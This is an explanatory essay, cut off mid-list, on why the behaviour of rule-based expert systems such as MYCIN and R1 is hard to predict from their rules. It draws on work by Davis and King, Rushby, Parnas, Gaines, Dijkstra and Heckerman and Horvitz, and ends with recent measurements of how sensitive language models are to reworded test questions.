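# Why the Behaviour of Knowledge-Based Systems Is Hard to Predict from Their Design

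## Knowledge-based systems and the gap between parts and behaviour

A knowledge-based system is a program that keeps its knowledge of a subject in an explicit store, separate from the procedure that reasons with it. The store usually holds facts, such as "leukaemia is a kind of cancer", and rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude or do this". An expert system is a knowledge-based system that does a specialist's task, such as diagnosing a disease or finding the fault in a machine. Work on the first of these programs began in the 1960s. By the 1980s they were configuring computers for a manufacturer and planning how to load army equipment onto aircraft.

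A specialist can judge whether any single rule in a knowledge-based system is sound, but predicting what all the rules will do together is much harder. Davis and King observed in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a survey first published in 1977, that even for very simple tasks the overall behaviour "may not be at all evident" from a review of the rules. A decade later, in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a study for NASA, Rushby (1988) quoted a similar warning from the computer scientist Peter Denning that designers of expert systems may be "unable to predict reliably their behavior in situations not tested".

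### An equation in place of a procedure

Rushby shows how these programs differ from ordinary ones with a temperature converter. A conventional version has two coded branches. If the user wants Celsius, the program computes c = (f − 32) × 5/9; otherwise it computes f = c × 9/5 + 32. The knowledge-based version stores a single declaration:

C = (F − 32) × 5/9

A general-purpose reasoning component then converts in either direction by solving the equation for whichever quantity is missing. The programmer has stated how two scales are related, but not how the machine will use that relation.

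This saves a line of code and removes the risk that the two branches disagree, but it also makes the program's behaviour harder to predict from its text. A reader could see from the two branches which arithmetic would run. The equation states a fact about temperatures, so the reader must also understand the solver to predict what the machine will do. This extra work is trivial for one equation but grows when the store holds several hundred rules. The tutorial *Knowledge-Based Systems* (1985) summed up the approach in a slogan, "Don't tell the program what to do, tell it what to know." Davis and King had already pointed out that reading the rules reveals more about what a system may know than about how it works.

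### Rules, working memory and the inference engine

In a rule-based system, the rules together form the rule base. Working memory holds the system's current facts about the case, which the rules read and change. A procedure called the inference engine repeatedly finds the rules whose conditions match working memory, picks one and carries out its action (the rule "fires").

Rules never call each other, so one rule can influence another only by leaving something in working memory that matches the other's conditions. Every rule can access everything in working memory. According to Davis and King, this indirect interaction lets builders add or delete a rule without rewriting the rest, which is a large part of the method's appeal, but it also makes the behaviour of the whole system harder to analyse.

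Their illustration is a program that adds two single-digit numbers. Written as an ordinary procedure it takes five lines, and the loop that does the counting is plain to see. Written as rules it also takes five, but no rule contains the loop, which comes about because the engine keeps returning to the same pair of rules. One rule checks that a certain symbol is absent from working memory, for no other reason than to stop the start-up step from happening twice. If the last rule moves to the top of the list, the system does not add at all. (The comparison is a little hard on the rules, which also store each result for later use.)

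Inference engines work in one of two directions. Fox explains in *A Short Account of Knowledge Engineering* that a data-driven engine starts from the available facts and applies the rules they satisfy, adding conclusions that may allow further rules to apply. A goal-driven engine starts from the conclusion it has to establish, looks for rules that would do so, and treats their unmet conditions as new goals or as questions for the user. The two engines behave quite differently on the way to a conclusion, although the logic linking it to the facts is the same.

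Many tasks also involve search, because each step offers several paths and most of them may lead nowhere. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* uses the example of a safe with three dials. Trying every combination is an algorithm, and it is certain to open the safe eventually. Listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that often shortens a search but isn't guaranteed to work. Builders could rarely do without heuristics. Stefik, Aikins and colleagues (1982) calculated in *The Organization of Expert Systems* that a program needing 25 milliseconds per candidate could examine about 3.6 million candidates in a full day, which is ten factorial, the number of ways to order ten items. The problem is acute for a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, because steps that serve one part of the goal can interfere with those that serve another.

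Two expert systems became standard examples in the field. Researchers at Stanford University built one of them, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on which drugs to give a patient with a bacterial infection, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. They had evidence that doctors needed help. In one hospital study cited in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an expert panel judged only 13% of decisions to prescribe such drugs rational. MYCIN questioned the doctor at a terminal, reasoned backwards from its goals, and could justify its advice by citing the rules behind it.

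The other system, R1, configured computers. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University built it for Digital Equipment Corporation, which let customers choose so freely among components that most orders were one of a kind. R1 took an order for a VAX-11/780 computer, added any missing parts, and drew diagrams showing technicians how to arrange the roughly 90 components. Its production version became known as XCON (Wright, 1993).

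MYCIN's individual rules were easy to follow, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that the medical experts could examine and criticise them without difficulty. Many rules carried a certainty factor, a number for how strongly to believe the conclusion. One rule is roughly this: if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is bacteroides. Facts also carried such numbers, on a scale from −1 (disconfirmed) to 1 (confirmed). A doctor can say whether 0.7 seems reasonable for that one inference, but it is harder to judge by eye how a final diagnosis will change once the engine has combined dozens of these numbers.

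### The same facts, two conclusions

Often several rules match at once. The engine's policy for choosing among them is called conflict resolution, and Davis and King list five versions of it. For example, an engine may take the first rule in the list, the most specific rule, or the one that matches the newest facts. A small example, adapted from two rules about anaemia in Fox's tutorial with a third added, shows how this seemingly minor choice can change the system's behaviour.

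- **Rule A.** If the patient has anaemia, and no plan exists yet, then the plan is an iron supplement.
- **Rule B.** If the patient has anaemia and an enlarged spleen, and no plan exists yet, then the plan is further investigation.
- **Rule C.** If the plan is an iron supplement, then the next step is a routine review.

Working memory begins with two facts: the patient has anaemia, and the patient has an enlarged spleen. The engine never fires the same rule twice on the same facts, a common safeguard against endless loops.

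| Cycle | Policy: first matching rule in the list | Policy: most specific matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B match. A fires: the plan is an iron supplement. | A and B match. B fires: the plan is further investigation. |
| 2 | Only C matches. C fires: the next step is a routine review. | Nothing matches. The engine stops. |
| 3 | Nothing new matches. The engine stops. | |
| Advice | Iron, then a routine review | Further investigation |

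The two runs use the same rules and facts but give the patient opposite advice. Fox explains that the second outcome is better because anaemia with an enlarged spleen may point to a significant disease, for which iron could be quite inappropriate. Yet a doctor reading Rule A alone might well approve it as sensible general advice. The knowledge that the special case should override the general one is in the engine's policy, so someone reading only the rule base will not find it. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that R1 also relied heavily on a policy of preferring the special case.

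Whether Rule C ever runs depends on which of two other rules the engine selected one cycle earlier, even though Rule C contains no reference to anaemia or the spleen.

Small changes to the example can affect the two policies differently. Without the enlarged spleen, both policies recommend iron, so this one fact changes only the second policy's recommendation. Swapping Rules A and B in the original example makes the first policy recommend investigation instead of iron. Davis and King describe a similar effect in a family of real programs written to simulate human memory, where some versions differed only by the exchange of two rules but behaved very differently.

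Rule order does not always matter, however. Stefik and colleagues set out conditions under which it is irrelevant: the data and the knowledge are reliable, neither changes with time, and the system only ever adds conclusions. They add that most real tasks do not meet these conditions. The anaemia rules depend on order because A and B each require that no plan exists yet, so firing one disqualifies the other. Without that requirement, all three rules would fire under either policy, and the system would recommend iron and investigation together. That result would be predictable but not very useful. MYCIN generally carried out every relevant rule and combined the results through their certainty factors, so its conclusions depended less on rule order and more on the values of those factors.

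A person can trace three rules by hand, but the system described in *R1* (McDermott, 1980) had 772, and it fired an average of 1,056 rules per order on a set of 50 test orders. After any given rule, an average of three different rules could fire next. The rules' conditions were tight enough that R1 seldom had to back out of a wrong choice, but a reader who wanted to predict its output from the rules would still have had to follow about a thousand steps while keeping track of everything in working memory. Rushby notes that conflict resolution can make it very difficult to predict even which rules a test will exercise, and proposes repeating each test under every conflict-resolution policy the engine offers, as the table above does for one patient.

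### Three things that "prediction" can mean

When people said that they could not predict a knowledge-based system, they did not all mean the same thing.

In the most direct sense, predicting a system's behaviour means knowing which answer it will give to a particular input. For the anaemia rules, that answer is definite once the policy is known. With a large system, the practical way to find out is usually to run it. The result is little help in predicting the next case because, as Rushby warns, very similar inputs may produce wildly different outputs.

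A second meaning concerns how often the answers will be right. Engineers express this as reliability, the probability that a program will run without failure for a specified time under specified circumstances. Rushby imagines a text editor with a reliability of 0.97 over eight hours when a secretary uses it but only 0.83 when a hacker does. The reliability of the anaemia rules also depends on the circumstances. Suppose that 2 of every 100 anaemic patients at a clinic have an enlarged spleen, and that iron is right for the other 98. Under the first-in-the-list policy, the system is right 98% of the time. In a ward for blood diseases where half of the patients have enlarged spleens, the same system is right half of the time.

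The remaining meaning is whether there is something the system will never do. Rushby calls such a requirement a minimum competency requirement, since it states how badly a system may perform. An example is AALPS, a planner that worked out how to load army vehicles and helicopters onto transport aircraft. Nobody could easily identify the best loading plan, or check that a given plan was the best. But the aircraft had to stay balanced at every stage of an unloading in flight, and a second program could test any plan for this by computing the centre of gravity. An operator who discarded every plan that failed the test could be confident about balance without knowing in advance what plan AALPS would produce.

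A high success rate is weak evidence that a system will never do something dangerous, especially where the dangerous cases are rare. At the clinic, the first-in-the-list policy has an excellent success rate, but it gives iron to every anaemic patient with an enlarged spleen, which a doctor might want to rule out absolutely.

Different users in the 1980s needed different kinds of prediction about how a system would behave. NASA was interested in cockpit aids that would diagnose faults or advise on fuel and thrust, though none yet existed. The Federal Aviation Administration set a numerical ceiling on the probability of catastrophic failure in flight-control systems, and the US Air Force had one for mission failure in military aircraft. Doctors had to act on the answer for one particular patient, and an error might be discovered only at an autopsy. Digital could accept a system that was right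 in a certain proportion of cases. Its 1979 agreement with McDermott called for a program that configured at least 75% of orders correctly and that staff could easily modify to deal with the rest.

Researchers gave two main explanations for why knowledge-based systems behave unpredictably even though their parts are readable. One was that the mathematics of linear systems and stability, which engineers use to predict how a machine will respond to untried conditions, does not apply to these programs. The other was that rules, search and knowledge interact in ways that cannot be discovered by inspecting the parts. Researchers also proposed five remedies: checking the rule base for contradictions and gaps, stating requirements and proving that the system meets them, extending control theory to rules and plans, studying the systems by experiment, and restricting the design so that behaviour follows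 from it.

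## The argument that engineering mathematics does not apply

An engineer who has tested an amplifier in a few conditions can often calculate how it will behave in untested ones. The calculation usually treats the amplifier as a linear system, one whose response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each. From the 1970s onwards, control engineers and computer scientists pointed out that engineers have no comparable way to predict the behaviour of programs, especially programs made of rules.

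### What an engineer can calculate

Take a system with one changing quantity, x, which might be the distance of a room's temperature from its usual level. At every step,

x(next) = 0.8x + input

If x starts at 0 and receives an input of 1 at the first step only, its values over three steps are 1, 0.8 and 0.64. If it instead receives an input of 3 at the second step only, they are 0, 3 and 2.4. With both inputs, they are 1, 3.8 and 3.04, the sum of the two series. Engineers call this property superposition. Because of it, one experiment with a single pulse is enough to predict the response to any sequence of inputs, since any sequence is a set of pulses of different sizes at different times.

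A system is stable if a small disturbance stays small or dies away. Suppose a knock raises x by 1. The disturbed run and an undisturbed one receive the same inputs, so the inputs cancel and the gap between the runs is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. After ten steps it is about 0.11. This holds for every starting value of x and every sequence of inputs. With a multiplier of 1.1, the gap would grow to about 2.6 after ten steps.

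The engineer may also have measured the multiplier wrongly. Sensitivity analysis means changing inputs or settings slightly to see how much the output changes. Under a steady input of 1, x settles at 5 if the multiplier is 0.8 and at about 6.7 if it is 0.85. A 6% error in the multiplier produces a 33% error in the output, but the engineer can calculate this in advance and knows that the system is stable either way.

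A knowledge-based system might contain the rule "if the temperature is above 100 degrees, then shut down the plant". At 99.9 degrees nothing happens, and at 100.1 the plant stops. Tests at 20, 60 and 99.9 degrees would all have the same result and would not reveal the shutdown a fraction of a degree higher. Superposition fails as well. If two heat sources each contribute 60 degrees, neither triggers the rule alone, but together they shut down the plant.

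### Parnas on discrete systems

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) developed this contrast into a general explanation of why software is unreliable. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years. The paper consists of eight short essays that he wrote when he resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for a proposed defence against nuclear missiles.

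Parnas begins with analog systems, such as amplifiers. Their components can settle at any of infinitely many values, and continuous functions, which have no jumps, describe the systems' behaviour. He writes that such a system "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs. The engineer has to keep each component within its normal operating range, and tests can confirm that it stays there.

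A discrete system is made of components, such as switches, that each have a finite number of stable states. Continuous mathematics does not help analyse these systems, but before computers they were small enough for engineers to test every state. Engineers could also handle systems that combined discrete and continuous behaviour. A circuit containing diodes has a few discrete operating states, and within each one continuous functions describe the currents. The shutdown rule on its own can be handled the same way, since an engineer can analyse the plant once for temperatures up to 100 degrees and once for higher temperatures.

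Digital computers were the first discrete systems with very large numbers of states. Parnas explains that their hardware is still reliable because manufacturers assemble it from many copies of small circuits that they can test exhaustively. Design errors usually occur in the parts that don't repeat. Software has vastly more states than those parts, and programmers seldom have a good reason to make it repetitive.

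Repetition greatly affects how many tests a system needs. Sixty identical switches that do not affect one another need only 120 tests, two for each switch. Sixty yes-or-no facts that a rule base may combine in any way have about 10¹⁸ combinations, and checking a million of them every second would take more than 36,000 years.

Parnas considered two substitutes for the missing mathematics. Programmers can divide software into small, well-organised modules or use logic, which can describe functions whose values jump. He thought both were worthwhile but insufficient. The modules interact under more conditions than a person can keep in mind, and the logical expressions describing a program were often harder to understand than the program itself.

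This argument is sound, but it applies as much to a payroll program as to an expert system. It explains why a few successful tests are little evidence of how any large program will behave in other cases. It gives no reason to expect a knowledge-based system to be less predictable than other software of the same size.

### The charge against heuristic programs

Parnas gave such a reason in a later essay of the same set, where he distinguishes two uses of the term "artificial intelligence", AI-1 and AI-2. AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. AI-2 is the technique of heuristic or rule-based programming, in which developers ask experts for their rules of thumb and write a program intended to follow them. A speech recogniser based on probability theory would be AI-1 but not AI-2.

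Parnas had seen outstanding work in AI-1 but found no method in it that was unique to the field. He called the AI-2 approach dangerous for two reasons. The rules people give turn out to be "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate", and developers extend the program by adding a new rule whenever they meet a case that the old rules do not handle. He thought this process usually produced a program that nobody understood well, and he trusted such programs even less than badly structured conventional ones.

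Neither reason depends on whether the system has continuous behaviour. A conventional program built by the same trial and error would be just as hard to predict. The reasons would not apply to a rule base derived carefully from a sound theory, even though its behaviour would still change abruptly at every threshold.

Parnas described some of his experience in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 column in *Communications of the ACM*. Early researchers who were trying to write programs that recognised printed characters asked people how they told an 8 from a B. These people could tell the characters apart, but the rules they proposed consistently failed in tests. Parnas also recalled examining a 1967 doctoral thesis on a program that answered typed questions about drawings. The program worked when its author demonstrated it, but Parnas repeatedly found examples on which it failed.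 The thesis supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users".

He had less evidence about expert systems in practical use. In 1985 he discussed one program that configured VAX computers, evidently R1. He had read that it was badly structured and had become very hard to maintain. He thought an algorithm could probably configure VAX computers, because they consist of well-understood, well-designed components. He believed conventional engineering could produce a better program, but he did not point to an existing one.

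The 2017 column also describes two situations in which heuristics are safe. In the first, several answers are acceptable and the heuristic only chooses among them or orders them for presentation. In the second, the heuristic speeds up a search that is guaranteed to find a solution or establish that none exists. The loading planner AALPS comes close to the first situation if an operator discards every plan that fails the balance check. Parnas regarded all other heuristic programming as untrustworthy, including machine learning, whose algorithms he considered heuristic and liable to fail in unusual situations.

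### Gaines on the missing analysis

Gaines, an electrical engineer at the University of Essex, had compared the two fields in *Control Engineering and Artificial Intelligence* ten years before Parnas's essays. He described control theory as a sequence of three tasks. The engineer first builds a model of the system from its observed inputs and outputs, then designs a controller for that model, and finally examines stability, which is how the whole system responds to disturbances, and sensitivity, which is how its performance changes if the model is slightly inaccurate.

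Gaines thought that the last task came closest to the central concern of control theory. Techniques for analysing stability, developed in the 1930s, had made control engineering a distinct subject, and the field was still weak where such techniques did not apply, including for most nonlinear systems. AI seemed to him to have no real equivalent. The nearest he could suggest was some notion of the "robustness" of a knowledge structure or a strategy.

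His one-sentence summary of the difference, which he said only a fool would attempt, was that control theory models continuous processes as linear systems, while AI models discrete processes as linguistic systems, meaning systems of symbols and statements. This difference matters when studying the effects of small errors. An engineer can change 0.8 to 0.85 in the equation above and calculate the effect, but it is not clear what a 6% error would be in the rule about anaemia and an enlarged spleen. One could delete the mention of the spleen or replace "and" with "or", but neither change is obviously small.

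Gaines still expected the success of any applied field of this kind, including AI, to depend mainly on techniques for studying stability and sensitivity, because "we need to know the potential effects of defects in our own knowledge". This is especially important for a system whose main component is a store of somebody's knowledge. He also expected the gap to narrow, and cited rules with graded conditions that had controlled a model steam engine better than the best linear controller.

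### How similar inputs come to have different outputs

Parnas and Gaines explain why smooth behaviour is not guaranteed, but a system might still behave smoothly most of the time. Rushby identifies features of knowledge-based systems that tend to make them unstable in practice.

Knowledge-based systems are hard to predict mainly because of the way they search. Several paths may succeed with different outcomes, and the conflict-resolution policy's choice among them may depend on minor variations in the form of the input, or even on irrelevant material in the knowledge base.

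The anaemia rules can show this. Suppose the engine fires whichever rule matches the newest fact in working memory, and ties go to the rule higher in the list. A nurse enters "anaemia" and then "enlarged spleen". Only Rule B mentions the spleen, so the system recommends further investigation. Another nurse enters the same two facts about the same patient in the opposite order. Now the newest fact is the anaemia, which both rules match, so the system fires Rule A because it is higher in the list, and recommends iron.

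Measures of uncertainty are another source of instability. An engine might multiply the certainty of a fact by the certainty factor of the rule that uses it, and act on any conclusion above 0.5. If a doctor enters a fact with certainty 0.72 and the rule has a certainty factor of 0.7, the conclusion has certainty 0.504 and the engine acts on it. If the doctor had entered 0.71, which no doctor can tell from 0.72, the conclusion would have had certainty 0.497 and the engine would have ignored it. Such cases may be rare, though, and only measurement can show how often they change the advice of a real system such as MYCIN.

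Rushby also points out that some engines sacrifice logical correctness for speed. Programs in the language Prolog consist of logical statements, and Prolog engines omit a time-consuming check. Without that check, an engine can reach conclusions that do not follow from the statements. A person could therefore reason flawlessly from the program's text and still predict the wrong answer.

Rushby concludes that extrapolating from the behaviour of AI software on test cases is very risky. He reasons about mechanisms and does not measure how often small changes disrupt an actual system, so his account shows how instability can arise but not how common it is.

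### Whether programs can be continuous

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra took the most extreme position on discontinuity, which he debated in print with Parnas and colleagues in *Teaching Computing Science* (1989). He gave the example of people testing whether a hammer suits a range of nails. They try it on the smallest and the largest, and if it works on both, they assume it will suit every nail in between. Dijkstra thought this reasoning was worthless for programs, because changing a single bit can have drastic consequences. He wrote that computing will never have a meaningful measure by which small changes have small effects.

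When a correspondent challenged the word "never", Dijkstra (1992) gave a short proof in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*. Suppose a store has n bits and flipping any one of them changes the stored value by at most 1. At most n flips turn any pattern of bits into any other, so no two values can be more than n apart. Eight bits could then hold only the numbers from 0 to 8. In ordinary binary notation they hold the numbers from 0 to 255, but flipping the leading bit changes the number by 128. Holding the same range without such heavy bits would take 255 bits. Dijkstra therefore restated "never" as "not as long as we refuse to pay an exponential price".

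The proof is about changes to the bits inside the machine. A user who enters 99.9 instead of 100.1 has made a small change in degrees, however many bits it flips, and small changes of that kind can have small effects. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) made this argument in direct reply to Parnas in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*. They call branching the most basic reason why a program's output may jump, but show that a program can branch without such a jump. One of their examples computes x/2 if x is above 2, and −5x + 11 otherwise. Both branches give 1 at x = 2, so a tiny disturbance that switches the branch there barely changes the output.

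The same holds for sorting. Every classic sorting program is full of branches, but if each number in a list changes by at most 1, then the number at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most 1. The three researchers built a largely automatic tool for proving continuity, and it succeeded on 11 of 13 algorithms that they knew to be continuous. They acknowledge that complete software systems are rarely continuous and present the method as a way of finding parts that are.

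Their treatment of route-finding is the most useful for knowledge-based systems. If the length of each road on a map changes slightly, the length of the shortest route also changes only slightly, but the route itself may switch to a completely different set of roads. Expert systems and planners mostly produce outputs that resemble the route rather than its length, such as a diagnosis, a configuration or a plan, so some small changes in input must make their outputs jump. Whether a jump matters depends on how the alternatives compare. A driver loses almost nothing by switching between two routes of nearly equal length, and the same may be true of two balanced loading plans. Switching a recommendation from further investigation to iron could seriously harm a patient. Rushby's observation that similar inputs may produce wildly different outputs does not distinguish harmless jumps from harmful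 ones.

A commentary on this work in Communications of the ACM suggests that testing succeeds in practice because programmers naturally aim for continuity. If so, the hammer test is less foolish for ordinary programs than Dijkstra thought. It would be riskier for a rule base built up by adding exceptions, since each exception is meant to make the system treat a particular case differently from similar ones.

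### Continuous systems that still surprise

Parnas's argument also has a weakness in its treatment of analog systems. Continuity means that an engineer can keep the change in the output as small as desired by keeping the change in the input small enough, but it does not determine how small the input change must be. An amplifier with a gain of 1,000 is continuous and linear, but it turns an input error of 0.001 into an output error of 1. The system x(next) = 2x, which is linear but unstable, amplifies an error by about the same factor in ten steps.

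Parnas conceded something like this in the 1989 debate, when he told Dijkstra that sensitivity to minor changes is not confined to digital technology. Near a resonance, he said, a slight change in frequency can have a very large effect, and engineers have seen structures collapse unexpectedly as a result. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that continuous systems hold no hidden surprises. Engineers are protected by a known limit on how much the system can magnify a change, and by proof that disturbances die away.

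Neural networks are a modern test of the point, since the calculations inside them are largely continuous. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse and Hess (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, while limiting how many times larger a change in the output could be than the change in the input. With a limit below 10, a model of 145 million parameters reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of a standard model required raising the limit to 10²⁶⁴. The network's actual sensitivity may be far lower than this worst-case limit, but the limit is too large to be a useful guarantee.

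In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested how sensitive language models are to changes in standard test questions that should not affect the answers. They added typing errors and stray spaces, padded questions with punctuation or blank lines, and had another model reword them. Reviewers found that 99.8% of the sampled questions still contained everything needed to answer them. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging word-level change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Rewording lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5.

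Some openly available models did worse. Padding lowered the accuracy of the smallest Llama model by 21.6 points. A single type of change altered the ranking of six such models in 63% of cases. When Romanou and colleagues made two changes in succession when testing one small model, the damage depended on which came first, much as a rule-based system's answer can depend on the order of its rules. They ran each test only once, so some of the variation may be random. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites similar earlier work, in which the best and worst wordings of a prompt produced scores 45 points apart for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

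These measurements do not contradict the mathematics of continuity, because the calculation has discrete steps at both ends. A typing error replaces one symbol with another, and the model finally has to pick one answer from a list. The measurements are evidence against the idea that continuous calculation between those steps will make a system predictable. However, most answers from the leading models did not change when a question was misspelt.

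### Why the mathematics works where it does

Gaines gives three reasons why linear theory succeeds with physical machines. First, almost any smooth physical process is nearly linear over a small enough range, though he makes an exception for bombs. Second, engineers usually build the systems they control, so they can choose linear ones. Third, they also choose the controller, and a linear controller with enough negative feedback, which counteracts deviations, tends to make the whole system appear linear.

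Two of these reasons concern the engineers' freedom to choose. When engineers applied control theory to biological and economic systems, which nobody had designed for their convenience, they had the same trouble as in AI, and assuming linearity was only partly successful. MYCIN's builders could not choose how infections behave. Digital, by contrast, designed the computers that R1 configured, which fits Parnas's view that configuring them suited conventional methods.

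Control engineers had also met discontinuity in their own field. Gaines reports that they were shocked in the 1950s to discover that the best controller for a linear system need not be linear. To bring such a system to a desired state in the shortest time, the controller must always apply the maximum force and change only its direction. It therefore makes abrupt decisions, much as a rule does. Engineers worked hard to derive these optimal controllers, but the controllers proved disappointing in practice because they were extremely sensitive to errors in the model of the machine or process under control.

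A cart that must travel 100 metres and stop in the least possible time shows the difficulty. If its motor and brakes are equally strong, the optimal controller accelerates at full power for 50 metres and then brakes at full power. If the brakes are 10% weaker than the model assumes, the cart will pass the stopping point at nearly a third of its top speed. A linear controller, which sets the force as a weighted sum of the remaining distance and the current speed, would take longer but still stop the cart in the right place.

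Gaines cites work by the control engineer A. T. Fuller showing that linear controllers performed almost as well as optimal ones and were far more robust when the plant changed. He blamed the definition of "optimal". Engineers had sought the best control of one prescribed plant, when they needed reasonable control of any plant within a range. His standard also applies to an expert system, because its rules are a model of their subject too and will be wrong in places.

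## The argument that rules, search and knowledge interact

The second explanation researchers gave for unpredictable behaviour is that a system can go wrong through the way its parts interact, even if every rule is right. Rules can clash through the facts they share, and a system that combines uncertain rules can count the same evidence twice. A deeper search can lead to a worse decision, and new knowledge can slow a program down. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

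### Trouble that no pair of rules shows

Suppose a medical system contains these four rules, adapted from an abstract example in Rushby:

- **Rule 1.** If the patient has a fever or a rash, then suspect an infection.
- **Rule 2.** If the patient has a rash or joint pain, then suspect an autoimmune disease.
- **Rule 3.** If you suspect an infection, then withhold steroids.
- **Rule 4.** If you suspect an autoimmune disease, then give steroids.

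A specialist might accept each of the four rules as a rough guide. A patient with only a fever gets no steroids, and a patient with only joint pain gets them. But a rash makes all four rules fire, and the system concludes that the doctor should both give and withhold steroids. Rules 3 and 4 are plainly opposites, but they conflict only if the same patient raises both suspicions. A reader also has to look at Rules 1 and 2 to see that a rash is enough.

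Rushby describes a hand-built system of 110 rules for diagnosing faults in a satellite's electrical supply. Those rules form 110 × 109 / 2 = 5,995 pairs, which an engineer could check in about 100 hours at one minute per pair. But the clash over steroids involves four rules, and 110 rules form 5,773,185 groups of four. Checking one group per minute would take 48 working years.

These counts are an upper limit, because most sets of rules share no facts. Programs can search for the sets that do. Builders can also keep rules apart. McDermott divided R1's rules into groups, one for each subtask of configuring a computer, so that rules for one subtask would not interfere with those for another. The grouping also let him leave conditions out of a rule if the subtask guaranteed them. This made the rules shorter, but someone reading a rule on its own could not see everything it depended on.

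### The dispute over modularity

Davis and King used the term "modularity" for the ease of adding and deleting rules. They suggested demonstrating it by removing rules from a system one by one. Many systems would still behave reasonably, they said, whereas removing a procedure from a conventional program generally cripples it.

Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) replied in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, which dates from 1986, that this idea of modularity mixed up two properties. A rule base is syntactically modular if a builder can change one rule and the program still runs without changes to the rest. It is semantically modular if the other rules also remain as valid as before. They accepted that rules are syntactically modular by design, but argued that rules with certainty factors are hardly ever semantically modular.

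Imagine a system that weighs newspaper reports. One rule concludes, with a certainty factor of 0.6, that a suspect was at the scene if the morning paper reports it. Another does the same for the evening paper. When two rules with positive factors x and y supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them like this:

combined factor = x + y − xy = 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84

The first report leaves a doubt of 0.4, and the second removes 60% of that doubt. This is reasonable if the papers made separate enquiries. If both interviewed the same witness, the second report adds no evidence and the factor should stay at 0.6. With five papers relying on that witness, the same calculation would raise the factor to 0.99.

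Translating certainty factors into probabilities shows how the formula depends on independence. Heckerman and Horvitz use the likelihood ratio, λ, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. They show that a positive certainty factor can be interpreted as (λ − 1)/λ, so a factor of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5. Multiplying the ratios for the two reports gives 6.25, and (6.25 − 1)/6.25 is 0.84, which is MYCIN's answer.

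But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the reports are conditionally independent. For a conclusion H and pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂, this means that

P(E₂ given H and E₁) = P(E₂ given H)

and that the same holds when H is false. In other words, for someone who already knew whether the suspect was there, the morning report would be no help in predicting the evening one. With a single witness, the morning report makes the evening one equally likely whether or not the witness was right. The second ratio is therefore 1, and the total stays at 2.5.

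A builder who knows about the shared witness can merge the two rules, but this requires checking every new rule against all the others that bear on the same conclusion, which modularity was supposed to make unnecessary.

Problems with more than two possible answers cause further difficulty. Heckerman and Horvitz imagine three urns, one with equal numbers of black and white balls, one with only white balls and one with only black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, replacing each one. If the first ball is black, the probability that the urn is the mixed one remains one third. If a white ball has already appeared, a black one proves that the urn is mixed. The rule "if the ball is black, then the urn is mixed" would therefore need a certainty factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. This is a serious restriction in medicine, because doctors usually have to choose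 between more than two diseases.

Another of their examples, borrowed from Kim and Pearl, concerns a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each have a probability of 1% on a given day, and that either one always triggers the alarm and nothing else does. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglary rises to about 50%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability of a burglary falls back to 1%. No fixed number can therefore represent how strongly the alarm suggests a burglary.

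Heckerman and Horvitz recommend influence diagrams, close relatives of belief networks, which represent each proposition as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. Burglary and earthquake both have arrows to the alarm, and a single table records how they interact by giving the probability of the alarm for each of the four combinations of causes. If the owner later remembers that it is April Fools' Day and that the neighbour who phoned about the alarm may be joking, only the table for the phone call has to change.

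This restores a weaker kind of modularity, but the table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no cause. Ten causes need 1,024 rows, although there are methods for estimating many of the entries from simpler judgements. The builder also has to get the arrows right, because leaving one out means assuming independence.

In *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz and Heckerman (2014) found the same hidden assumption in INTERNIST-1, another influential medical system. Neither paper shows how often the assumption led to wrong advice. Rushby reports that MYCIN's developers varied its certainty factors and found that the exact values made little difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but changing individual numbers does not test whether the system has counted the same evidence twice. The difference between 0.6 and 0.84 would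 matter more in a system that acted only on conclusions above 0.7.

Heckerman and Horvitz exempt rules that hold without exception, such as "if two lines are parallel, then they do not intersect". No further rule can make that false. But the exemption covers only statements of fact, not rules about what to do. The effect of the anaemia rules, for example, depends on whether another rule has already chosen a plan.

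### When a deeper search gives a worse decision

A chess program usually cannot search to the end of the game. It searches a certain number of moves ahead and scores the positions there with a heuristic evaluation function. It then works backwards on the assumption that each player will choose their own best move. This procedure is called minimax. Programmers generally assumed that searching deeper would improve play.

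Dana Nau showed in a 1979 doctoral thesis and later papers that searching deeper can make a game-playing program less likely to choose a correct move. He studied mathematical models of games in which the program must rely on an imperfect evaluation function because its search stops before the end of the game. The effect, which researchers called pathology, occurred in a large class of these games.

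A simplified model shows how it can happen. Every position offers two moves, wins and losses are scattered at random among the final positions, and the evaluation function misjudges 1% of positions at any depth. A player can win from a position if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. There are three cases:

- If neither move wins, misjudging either of the resulting positions makes the player's position look won. The chance of error is about 2%.
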